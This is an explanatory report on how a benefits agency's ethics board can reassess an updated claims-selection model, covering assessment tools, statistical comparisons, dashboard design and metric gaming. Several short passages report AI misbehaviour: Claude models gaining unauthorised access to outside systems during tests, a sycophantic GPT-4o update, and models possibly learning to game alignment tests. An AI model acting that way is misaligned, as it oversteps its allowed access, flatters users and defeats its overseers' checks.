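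### When an updated system is still the same one

Philosophers have long argued about how much of a thing can change before it becomes a different thing. Ferrario (2026) applies this problem to AI in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*. On his account, a system remains the same system only if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements it must meet in its setting) and its "trustworthiness level" (how far it meets them).

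Ferrario's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease spreads among older people, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds rules to reduce unfairness by age and a feature that explains each result. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that different patients now get much the same explanation. The provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario sides with the clinicians because the new rules and explanations altered the system's profile, unless its documents had provided for the changes.

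Taken literally, the condition about levels is too strict for an ethics board, because any improvement would create a new system. A more useful test is whether anything the board relied on has changed. When it approves a model, the board can list what it relied on, for example that a person makes the final decision and that the firm trains the model only to find errors. The second is no longer true of version 2.2, so the board has to review the model again even though its purpose is the same.

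### What to assess

Some items are measurements, such as the unfounded share in each group and the number of days claimants go without payments. The agency must keep the definitions on its indicator sheets unchanged between the two assessments.

Other items need judgement, such as whether the use of the model is justified and whether people can really appeal. Checklists often handle these poorly. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) criticises them for asking mostly yes-or-no questions. The answer to "Can claimants appeal?" stays yes after an update even if the wait for a decision has gone from 30 days to 90. Zhou and Chen would replace the checklist with an assurance case, a method from safety engineering that sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence, for experts or regulators to check. The agency might claim that anyone it wrongly investigates gets their payments back within a week,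 and attach the payment records. After an update, the board can go through the evidence and discard whatever describes only the old version.

The assessment should also include the views of the people affected, who may notice harms that nobody thought to measure. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment*, propose consulting them repeatedly and adding measures as new impacts emerge. Adding measures conflicts with keeping the assessment the same, but the agency can leave the old questions unchanged and report the new ones separately until they have a baseline. The agency should not confuse approval with benefit, as the popularity of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

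### Three existing instruments

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for these measures, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, and some requirements are stricter at higher levels. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. After that, they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that they may also need to update their privacy and security assessments after a significant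 modification.

The scores are hard to compare over time. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, an unknown answer therefore counts as the lowest risk, so the score can rise as the department learns more about its system, even if nothing has got worse. The government has also revised the questionnaire and planned to keep the previous version available only until the end of 2025. A department with an assessment on the old form should complete both forms once, or it will not know whether the system or the questions changed its score.

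The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment becomes compulsory for systems like the agency's in December 2027, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Public bodies must carry it out before they first use most types of stand-alone high-risk system. The assessment has no score, but it must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. After the first use, a deployer must update any element it considers out of date. The agency would therefore decide for itself whether version 2.2 had changed anything, and the article does not require it to measure errors by group first.

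The third instrument, ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), is an international standard with guidance for any organisation developing or using AI. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, organisations should reassess a system if its intended use, users, operating environment, customers' expectations or the relevant law changes. These include changes outside the software, which the agency could otherwise overlook.

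| | Canada | EU | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Federal departments | Public bodies and some companies | Any organisation that chooses to |
| Result | A score and one of four levels | A written description | A documented assessment |
| After a change | The department must review and update it | The deployer must update what it considers out of date | The standard recommends reassessment |

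Canada's tool comes closest to requiring a true repeat of the assessment after a change. But neither it nor the EU's article includes a method for telling whether the change caused the difference between the two assessments.

### Four ways to compare

The agency makes a simple before-and-after comparison of 1,500 investigations from March to May, under version 2.1, and 1,500 from June to August, under version 2.2. It keeps the cut-off the same and waits until investigators have finished every case. The unfounded share falls from 60 per cent (900 cases) to 55 per cent (825), as the firm predicted.

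The standard error shows how far a difference like this typically varies by chance. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, it is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.6 × 0.4/1,500 + 0.55 × 0.45/1,500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The estimated gain is 5 points. Its 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 1.5 to 8.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

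Among online claims (group A), unfounded investigations fell from 720 of 1,200 to 621, or from 60 to about 52 per cent. Among paper claims (group B), they rose from 180 of 300 to 204, or from 60 to 68 per cent. The interval for this 8-point rise is 0.3 to 15.7. It barely excludes zero, so the evidence of harm is weak, but the true rise could be almost twice the estimate. Group B's quarterly figure would not have set off either of the board's existing alarms, because it is below the 70 per cent threshold and just inside the three-month control limit of 68.5.

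This design cannot show that the update caused any of these changes. Summer claimants may differ from spring ones, or a new claim form may have prevented some mistakes.

**Comparison group.** One of the other twelve agencies with the model has an office of similar size that has not installed the update. Its unfounded share fell from 60 to 57 per cent over the same months, also with 1,500 investigations on each side. Subtracting its gain from the agency's leaves

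(60 − 55) − (60 − 57) = 2 points

Statisticians call this difference-in-differences, and Havrda and Rakova list it among the methods that AI assessment could borrow from public policy. The interval now runs from −3 to 7, because the calculation combines four uncertain figures. The update may have helped, had no effect or made things slightly worse overall.

The method assumes that, without the update, both offices' figures would have changed by the same amount. The agency can check whether the figures moved together over the previous year, though they might not have continued to do so. It should also ask for the other office's figures on paper claims. If the unfounded share rose by 8 points there too, the update probably did not cause the rise. If it fell by 3 points, the estimated harm to paper claimants grows from 8 points to 11.

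Without a comparison office, the agency can use its own history in an **interrupted time series**. It fits a line to the monthly figures before the update, extends the line, and measures how far the later figures depart from it. If the unfounded share had already been falling by a point a month, it would have averaged 57 per cent from June to August without the update, and only 2 points of the 5-point fall could be attributed to the update.

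This method needs a long record. With 500 investigations a month, a trend estimated from three months of data has a margin of error of about 3 points a month either way, which is too wide to be useful. With twelve months of data, the margin is about 0.4 points a month. Even then, the method cannot separate the effect of the update from the effect of anything else that happened on 1 June.

The agency can run both versions on the same month's 10,000 claims. Suppose each selects 500, and 400 of these are the same claims. The versions differ only in the 100 claims that each selects alone. If investigators check all 600 claims and find that 70 of the old version's 100 separate selections are unfounded, compared with 45 of the new version's, the new version is better by 25 cases in 500, or 5 percentage points. The interval is 2.3 to 7.7 points, which is narrower than the one from three months of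 data before and after the change, but this method requires 100 extra investigations.

Changes in season or benefit rules cannot explain this difference, because both versions processed the same claims. The agency can also run the test before launch and see immediately whether the new version selects different kinds of people. But investigators must not know which version selected a claim, and the test cannot show how staff and claimants will react once the new version is in use. The agency should therefore run this test first and compare itself with another office after launch.

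### Making ratings comparable

Items that rely on human judgment need similar care, because raters who know which version is new may expect it to be better. The agency could take 100 case files, 50 from each version, remove the dates and version numbers, and shuffle them. Two people would then decide separately whether each claimant had a fair chance to explain before the payments stopped.

Suppose they agree on 80 files, and each answers yes for 75 of the 100. That sounds reliable, but two people who said yes 75 per cent of the time at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

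κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With a kappa of 0.47, the raters probably understand "a fair chance" differently. They should discuss some practice files, agree on a written definition, and rate a fresh set before anyone compares the two versions. There is little evidence on how well people agree when they rate the ethics of AI systems, so a board should not assume that its raters agree well.

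Raters' standards can also change. Suppose the raters give the old version's files an average of 3.0 out of 4 for fairness in spring, and the new version's files 2.7 in autumn. In between, a newspaper has reported on a family that lost its home during an investigation, and the raters have become stricter. If they rate the old files again in autumn and give them 2.5, the new version is slightly better by their current standard. The board should see all three figures, because the stricter standard may be the right one, in which case the old version was less fair than the board thought.

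Blinding does not work for some questions, such as whether the agency should use a model at all, because the board needs to know what the model does and whom it affects. For these questions, members can write down their views before the discussion so that the most confident speaker does not decide for everyone.

### Do assessments change decisions?

There is little evidence that ethics assessments alter decisions. In *Brokering Ethics* (2025), Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, a one-page set of questions from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. Two described cases where it had helped stop a project that was too risky. Five described projects that went ahead because the exercise had shown how to deal with people's concerns. Others used it to add items to a risk register or to brief senior managers.

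These tools can matter, at least according to their users, but most of the interviewees championed the canvas, and seven worked for the organisation that publishes it. People who ran workshops often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, and Worth and colleagues found no formal evaluation of whether the tool had led to change. One interviewee complained that "it doesn't link to the enforcement work". Worth and colleagues also did not test whether repeating an assessment after an update makes any difference.

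The agency could collect better evidence with little extra work by asking each board member to record, before and after reading the assessment of version 2.2, whether they would keep, restrict or suspend that version. If nobody changes their mind over several updates, the board should ask whether the assessment is worth the effort.

### Can gains for some cancel harm to others?

In the three months after the update, the agency carried out 99 fewer unfounded investigations of online claims than in the three months before, but 24 more of paper claims. Adding these changes together gives a net improvement of 75. Critics of ethical scoring object that the 24 paper claimants do not benefit when 99 online claimants avoid an unfounded investigation. The philosopher John Rawls similarly objected that utilitarianism treats separate people as if they were one.

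The objection applies to real instruments such as Canada's questionnaire, where a department can score up to 55 risk points for its data and up to 52 for its impact on people. If an update removes five points of data risk and adds five points of harm to claimants, the total stays the same. A 15 per cent deduction for strong enough safeguards moves a system with 95 of the 169 points from Level III, "high impact", to Level II, regardless of whom the safeguards protect. Ferrario's trustworthiness level also combines many requirements into one signal, so a gain in one could hide a loss in another.

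Every policy helps some people more than others, and a board that refuses to add up effects across groups may block changes that would spare many people an investigation. This is a fair argument for considering overall gains, but it does not require a single total. The board can set minimum standards for every group and weigh overall gains only among options that meet them. For example, it might require that the unfounded share stay below 70 per cent in each group and that no update raise it by more than five percentage points in any group. Version 2.2 meets the first requirement but, on the best estimate, fails the second.

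Minimum levels also pose difficulties, because the board still has to choose the numbers and decide who bears the burden of proof when the data are uncertain. With 300 paper claims under each version, the margin of error is nearly eight points, so even if nothing had changed, the agency could not prove within a quarter that the rise was under five points. It would need about 740 paper claims under each version, or more than seven months of claims for each. The board could reasonably act on the best estimate in the meantime, because the claimants did not ask for the update and should not have to bear the risk while the agency gathers data.

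In this case the board does not have to choose between the groups, since the agency kept version 2.1 in working order. Its record of the decision might read:

> The agency will use version 2.2 for online claims and return paper claims to version 2.1. Unfounded investigations of paper claims rose by 8 points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 15.7), above our limit of 5. We are not convinced that the update caused the overall improvement, because a similar office improved without it. One member would have kept version 2.2 for everyone. We will reconsider when the firm has tested both versions on the same paper claims.

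## Designing the display

The benefits agency's ethics board is meeting to decide on version 2.2 of the model. The share of unfounded investigations has fallen from 60 to 55 per cent overall but risen from 60 to 68 per cent among paper claims. If the board's page opens with a large green 55 and shows the figure for paper claims in a table near the end, the board may well approve the update for everyone, even though every number on the page is correct.

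### Seven principles

| Principle | Reason | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Order the page by the decisions the board must make | Members need to know what the figures are for | The page follows the layout of the database or the agency's departments |
| Put the worst results first | Members may run out of time before the last row | An average comes first and hides the group that is doing badly |
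| Show uncertainty beside each figure | A small group's figure can move several points by chance | Members read 68 per cent as safely below a threshold of 70 |
| Let readers open every figure to see the evidence | A member who doubts a figure can check it during the meeting | The only person who can explain the figure is not in the room |
| Put the source on every export | People copy figures into minutes, slides and letters | Six months later, nobody can tell which version of the model a slide describes |
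| Give each role its own view | A lawyer and an engineer are responsible for different things | Everyone gets all forty indicators and reads none of them properly |
| Mark gaps as gaps | Readers can mistake missing evidence for an absence of problems | A requirement that nobody tested disappears from the page |

Uncertainty matters most near a threshold. The 68 per cent comes from 300 investigations, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 63 to 73. The true share may already be above the board's agreed limit of 70 per cent, but readers can't tell that from the single figure.

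The evidence behind a figure should also be shown in layers. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that too little detail about an agent's actions undermines oversight, while too much can overwhelm people. If the agency's document-collecting agent takes forty steps on a claim, the first layer could be one line listing the documents it found and those it couldn't find. Selecting that line would open the full trace.

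### A dashboard tested at a bank

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas built with researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada. It displays the results of tests on a language model before deployment and doesn't monitor a system in use. But its readers are in much the same position as an ethics board, because they have to approve a model using evidence that engineers produced.

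Before VERA, an engineer ran the tests and brought a summary slide to the review meeting. In one review, somebody asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. Answering meant searching a 209-line log for ten responses.

VERA organises its results using COMPL-AI, an independent attempt by ETH Zurich and two partners to turn the EU's AI Act into 18 technical requirements. Public tests can measure twelve of them. For a thirteenth, environmental impact, VERA records the energy that the test run used. The other five depend on human review or signed statements, and VERA labels them so that nobody mistakes them for measurements. It lists failed requirements first, and a reviewer can open any score to see the tests behind it and one of the model's answers. Every export identifies the run that produced it.

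Some of these features came from mistakes. A reviewer once mistook the score from a simple substitute test for the result of the proper test because the screen showed both in the same way. VERA now flags results from substitute tests on the screen and in every export. The team also noticed that reviewers lost interest if they had to log in before seeing anything, though it did not measure this.

To find out whether the dashboard helped, the researchers asked people at the bank to answer six factual questions about one completed evaluation from its raw files, and then six matching questions on VERA. Ten people finished:

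| | Raw files | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 27 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Count the results in each band, such as failed or healthy | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rank a requirement by weakness | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Read a score and its interval | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Find which tests produced a score | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Find one of the model's answers | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
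| Count the tests that had run | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Median time per question | 56 seconds | 30 seconds |

Seven of the ten people got more answers right with VERA, and the other three did equally well with and without it. If the dashboard made no difference, a result this one-sided would be unlikely (p = .016). The difference in time was not statistically significant (p = .064), as three people were slower with VERA.

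Thirteen of the 15 extra correct answers came from the first two kinds of question, where VERA had already done the sorting and classifying. This is encouraging for designers of a board's page, because it suggests that people are more reliable at reading a classification than at working it out themselves. It also makes the choice of classification more important, since readers will probably adopt it.

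People were worse at counting the tests that had run when they used VERA, which groups tests under requirements, than when they used the log, which lists them line by line. With ten people this could be chance, but grouping could plausibly make tests harder to count. That is a serious problem for a board, which may not notice what is missing if it can't see how much testing took place. Quériaux and colleagues concluded that the summary and the full list should be one click apart.

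The study is weak evidence about ethics boards. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In the VERA half, participants also had links to a view already filtered for the question, which saved time. VERA is meant for compliance and risk staff, but nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, and none was known to work in compliance or risk. The tenth had a role outside machine learning, answered one of the six questions correctly in each half, and gave up on seven of the twelve overall. Four more people dropped out before they reached the dashboard. The questions tested whether people could find facts, which is easier than deciding whether to approve a model.

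Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what they could do. They rated VERA 4.36 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.11 for ease of starting an evaluation, but only five of the nine who tried to start one succeeded at the first attempt.

The agency should therefore test its own page instead of asking members whether they like it. Before launch, it could give each member a sample page and ask six questions with known answers, such as which group is doing worst and how many investigations have no result yet. If most members get a question wrong, the agency should redesign that part of the page.

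### What one number hides

VERA's summary opens with a gauge called the Trust Factor, a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1. Cyber resilience counts for 35 per cent, toxicity for 25, and privacy and robustness for 20 each. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the calculation is

0.35 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.664

or 66.4 out of 100. This puts the model in the orange band, between 40 and 70. Someone who reads only the gauge will not know that cyber resilience scores 0.375, low enough for the band below.

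The perfect robustness score is also less impressive than it looks, because the bank's server did not supply the information that the proper test needs. VERA ran a simpler check instead, which all four models in the trial passed. The privacy test scans 230 artificial bank documents rather than the model, so every model gets 0.728. These two scores add 34.6 points to Llama's total of 66.4, and would add the same number to the total of any of the other three models.

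The weights matter as much as the scores. The last column below recalculates the total with each of the four scores counting equally:

| Model | Cyber resilience | Toxicity (higher is better) | Trust Factor | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 58.9 | 65.1 |

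With equal weights, three of the models move from orange to green, and Llama and Gemma overtake Mistral, although no test result has changed. Under the original weights, Mistral has the highest Trust Factor, but it also has the worst score for toxicity. A bank choosing a customer chatbot might care more about toxicity than about the total.

Quériaux and colleagues describe the gauge as a navigational aid, not a verdict. That is a reasonable use for a composite, because an overseer responsible for hundreds of models needs some way to decide which to look at first. Sorting them by their lowest score would often work better, though. VERA also records the weights with each run, so a reviewer can at least find out how much each score counted. A composite should appear next to its lowest component and should never be the only figure with a threshold. The agency has few enough indicators to do without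 a composite.

### Overseeing without redoing the work

A display can also lead people to redo the AI's work instead of overseeing it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee a language model that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. At first most of them tried to grade every answer themselves and compare their marks with the model's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

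The participants then designed a better screen on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the tests, for example to find students who had just failed or answers where the model was least confident. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because it encouraged people to go through every test. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. Nobody tested whether these designs improved oversight, and none of the participants had overseen AI grading before, so the designs are ideas to try.

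The agency's board could fall into the same habit when it reads case files. If a file opens with the claim form and the investigator's notes, members may start deciding whether they would have paid the claim. The agency can instead open each file with the board's question, such as whether the claimant had a fair chance to explain before the payments stopped.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study, which followed eight tutors for three months. They reviewed conversations between students and an AI assistant on a university statistics course, and wrote comments on how the assistant should behave. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. In week nine, the researchers added six features, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones.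 The tutors liked both but remained unsure whether their work mattered, and the assistant's instructions had changed only once in response to it.

The tutors also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give. A screen can reveal such disagreements, but somebody with authority has to settle them. The tutors' preferences may not last, since they had only about three weeks with the new features. The more useful lesson for an ethics board is that its page should show what happened after its last decision. If the board asked the agency to restore payments faster and the delay has not changed, members need to see that before they discuss anything new.

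*Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A well-designed dashboard can strengthen that illusion. One safeguard is to list the actions the board can take beside each problem. Members will then at least know when their power is limited, for example when all they can do is write to management.

### Dashboards made with generative AI

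Language models can now write the code for a dashboard in minutes, or answer questions about the data without one. Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues interviewed 16 dashboard experts in 14 countries for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Thirteen expected dashboards to survive, partly because many people ask the same questions every week or month. One pointed out that clicking a filter is still quicker than typing a question and waiting for the answer.

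The interviews show that putting the worst results first conflicts with keeping the page familiar, because rows move from month to month and regular readers learn where things are. Dhanoa and colleagues recommend keeping the structure stable and letting the content change. The agency can do this by giving each panel a permanent place and sorting only the rows inside it.

Views for different roles create a similar problem. Two interviewees worried that people with personal dashboards would lose their shared picture of the data, and one feared a "death of a thousand dashboards". The agency can limit this by calculating every figure once and using the same name for it in every view. A lawyer may then see fewer figures than an engineer, but any figure they both see will have the same value.

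Several of the experts complained that AI-generated charts look convincing and are hard to check. One of them had seen a chart with the months in alphabetical order along what looked like a numerical axis, and a mock-up with a wrong figure written directly into its code. These are anecdotes, but tests of AI-generated displays have also found faults. *DashArena* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of 30 dashboards that had passed every automated check found defects in 21, mostly in the calculations, the presentation or the coverage of the analysis. *DEEPCHART* (2026) explains that such faults are easy to miss because a chart looks fine when a model extracts the wrong number and then draws it correctly.

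The agency can still use a language model to write the code for its dashboard. An analyst should test the code on several months of claims for which the right figures are known, then freeze it so that only the data changes each month. If a model redrew the page for every meeting, someone would have to check the whole page every time.

### Summaries written by a language model

The strongest argument for an AI-written summary is that a few plain sentences could help board members who have never read a control chart, such as a claimant's representative or a philosopher, to take part. Members may also use AI whether or not the agency provides it. Goodwin's *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that company directors are beginning to use it to digest board papers. They may not want to admit it. Bolton's *Using AI on board papers* (2026) quotes Nicholas Davis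 of the University of Technology Sydney as saying that directors who do admit it become defensive when others at the table disapprove. *AI use by directors and boards* (2026), guidance from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), lists putting board papers into public AI tools and relying on a summary without reading the papers among its red flags. An official summary would make members less tempted to use public tools, but it could encourage them to rely on the summary without reading the papers.

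Human summaries contain mistakes too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found inaccuracies in both kinds. They rated the AI's version higher in 25 of 70 cases, often because it left out less.

A reader who sees only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out, and AI checkers are not much help in finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers that compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation. The checkers scored pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. Guessing would rank the flawed note lower half the time. Across eight designs, the checkers scored it lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing.

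Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the complete notes.

Summaries can also overstate findings. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a manual check of five research papers written by AI. The numbers were almost always right, and the most common error was a conclusion broader than the study supported. Five papers is a very small sample, but this kind of error is a particular problem for a board because checking the figures will not reveal it.

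Suppose a language model writes this for the agency's board: "Version 2.2 reduced unfounded investigations from 60 to 55 per cent, as the provider predicted." Both numbers are correct, but the sentence omits the rise among paper claims. It also attributes the improvement to the update, although a similar office achieved part of that improvement without it.

Human review helps if the reviewer knows the subject. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, which found six omissions and one fabricated treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft deleted the fabrication, but the least experienced left it in. Board members, like that doctor, usually lack the experience to catch such errors, so the agency cannot leave the checking to them.

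The agency does have an advantage over a hospital, because it knows in advance what a summary must contain. It can keep a list of required facts:

- the worst result for any group, with its interval
- every threshold crossed
- every change to the model
- every gap in the evidence
- every overdue action

Software can fill in the current values, and a checker can look for each one in the summary. The head of claims analysis would then read the text for overstatement and sign it. The summary should be labelled as written by a language model, and each sentence should link to the figure it describes. The summary should come after the figures, so that members see the results before they read an interpretation.

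### One page for the board

For the meeting about version 2.2, the agency's page could have seven panels, from top to bottom:

| Panel | What it shows at this meeting | What a member can open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Keep version 2.2 for all claims, restrict it, or return to version 2.1 | The board's reasons for approving version 2.1 |
| 2. Results by group | Paper: 68% unfounded (63 to 73), up from 60%, over the limit of 5 points for an update. Online: 52% (49 to 55), down from 60%. All claims: 55% | The indicator sheet and the investigators' closing decisions |
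| 3. Change over time | One control chart for each group, with the update marked on 1 June | Monthly figures and the version timeline |
| 4. Possible causes | Investigators' ratings now count for 20% of the training objective. A similar office improved from 60% to 57% without the update | The full comparison, with its margin of error, and the random-sample results |
| 5. People affected | Days without payments, successful appeals, and ten case files chosen at random | Complete traces without names |
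| 6. Gaps | No data on rent arrears. No breakdown by age. Only 200 unselected claims checked each month | What it would take to fill each gap |
| 7. Earlier decisions | Each action the board asked for, with the person responsible and the result so far | The minutes, including any dissent |

The total comes last in the second panel, in the same type size as the others. The agency can't leave it out, because the provider predicted that total and the board should be able to compare the prediction with the result. Words such as "over the limit" appear beside any colour. VERA's bands rely on colour alone, which Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for colour-blind readers.

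The panel on gaps needs the most discipline, because the agency will be tempted to drop a gap that has appeared at four meetings in a row. Each gap should stay on the panel until someone fills it or the board decides in writing that it doesn't matter. The agency should also distinguish a zero from a blank, so that readers don't confuse "no complaints" with "complaints office did not report."

A short summary could go below the seventh panel, and a line at the bottom would list the model versions, the dates of the claims, the date of the calculation and the name of the person who approved the page. The same line should appear on any chart a member copies from the page.

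Between meetings, the agency updates the page monthly, using the same layout. Each month covers only about 100 paper investigations, so a result of 68 per cent would have an interval of roughly 59 to 77. Showing that wider interval should discourage members from demanding an explanation for every small rise.

### The regulator's view

*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce rules. At the agency, investigators do the first job and need the evidence on the claim in front of them. The head of claims analysis does the second and needs every indicator. The board needs the page above. The regulator enforces rules across many organisations, so its view should start with the provider's model rather than one agency's decision.

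The first panel would list all thirteen agencies that use the model, with the version each one runs, the date it installed that version, and its results for each group. If paper claimants are doing worse at every agency with version 2.2 and at none with version 2.1, the regulator should contact the provider. If only one agency has the problem, its own staff or procedures are a more likely cause.

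Putting the worst agency first is risky because small offices' figures vary the most. Suppose a small office investigates 50 paper claims a quarter, and 60 per cent of its investigations are unfounded in the long run. Chance alone would raise its figure to 70 per cent or more in about one quarter out of ten. The list should show the regulator the intervals, and could be sorted by the lower end of each interval instead of by the figure. This puts the agencies with the strongest evidence of a problem at the top.

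Other panels would cover serious incidents, complaints that reached the regulator directly, and requirements for which an agency has supplied no evidence. The regulator has less use for the agency's list of actions, unless it ordered one of them. It needs to search by date and version because it often gets involved months after the event. For the same reason, the agency should save an exact copy of the page the board saw at each meeting. If the regulator later asks why the board approved an update, a page recalculated with newer data would show figures the members never saw.

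## Checking that the dashboard can be believed

The benefits agency's staff prepare the page that its ethics board relies on. They collect the data, decide which cases to show and explain the results, while the software firm controls what its model writes to the log. Most of these people are probably honest, but they all look better when the figures do. As a result, an error that flatters the agency may last for years, while several people will soon be looking for one that makes it look bad.

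Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use an economic model to explain how a vendor's paperwork can be in order while its system goes on doing harm. The vendor chooses how open to inspection the system will be and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then chooses how closely to monitor it. Penalties depend on evidence, and openness produces evidence, so the vendor makes the system just open enough to meet the customer's purchasing rules. Its effort at prevention is then

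*e* = (λ*F*/*k*) × (*H* + Δ)

Here *e* is how far the vendor reduces the probability of harm, λ*F* is the scale of the penalties and *k* is the cost of prevention. *H* rises with the evidence that the vendor and customer produce, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits. The vendor stops raising *e* once it is large enough to eliminate the harm.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent without any prevention. If there are no independent audits and switching vendors would be very expensive for the customer, the vendor reduces this to 37 per cent. Making switching cheaper lowers it to 27 per cent, and adding strong audits lowers it to zero. Strong enough audits work even when the customer can't switch at all, which matters to an agency that has built its whole claims process around one model. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes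 audits that the vendor cannot weaken, which are hard to obtain.

### How the figures go wrong

The simplest way a dashboard can mislead is by omitting a case. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on this kind of search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the fourth incident, but its first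 list looked complete until staff needed the records for another purpose.

Changing a definition can improve a figure without improving how anyone is treated. Suppose the agency starts to count an out-of-date phone number as a real error. If that reclassifies 30 of the month's 300 unfounded investigations, the unfounded share falls from 60 to 54 per cent, even though investigators still visited the same 300 people.

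People who know the facts sometimes leave them out. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that Cruise had not shown it the whole video, which Cruise disputed.

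Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had intended to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. A regulator could have checked every sentence of the first report, found them all accurate, and still not known about the dragging.

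The last failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the agency's managers want a lower unfounded share, they can leave 60 of the 300 unfounded cases open at the end of the month. The dashboard will then show 240 unfounded cases out of 440, or 55 per cent.

They could also raise the model's cut-off score so that it selects only 250 claims, of which 125 contain a real error. The unfounded share falls to 50 per cent, but the agency now finds 125 errors a month instead of 200. This isn't obviously cheating, since 175 fewer people face a pointless investigation, and the board might prefer it. But the board should make that choice knowingly, instead of seeing 50 per cent and concluding that the model has improved.

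Developers of frontier models face the same problem with alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on these tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game them.

The usual defence against gaming is to pair each indicator with another that gets worse when somebody games the first. The indicator sheet already shows the number of unfinished cases beside the unfounded share, and it should show the number of errors found there too. The board can also keep one or two of its checks secret until it carries them out.

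### Counting, sampling and recalculating

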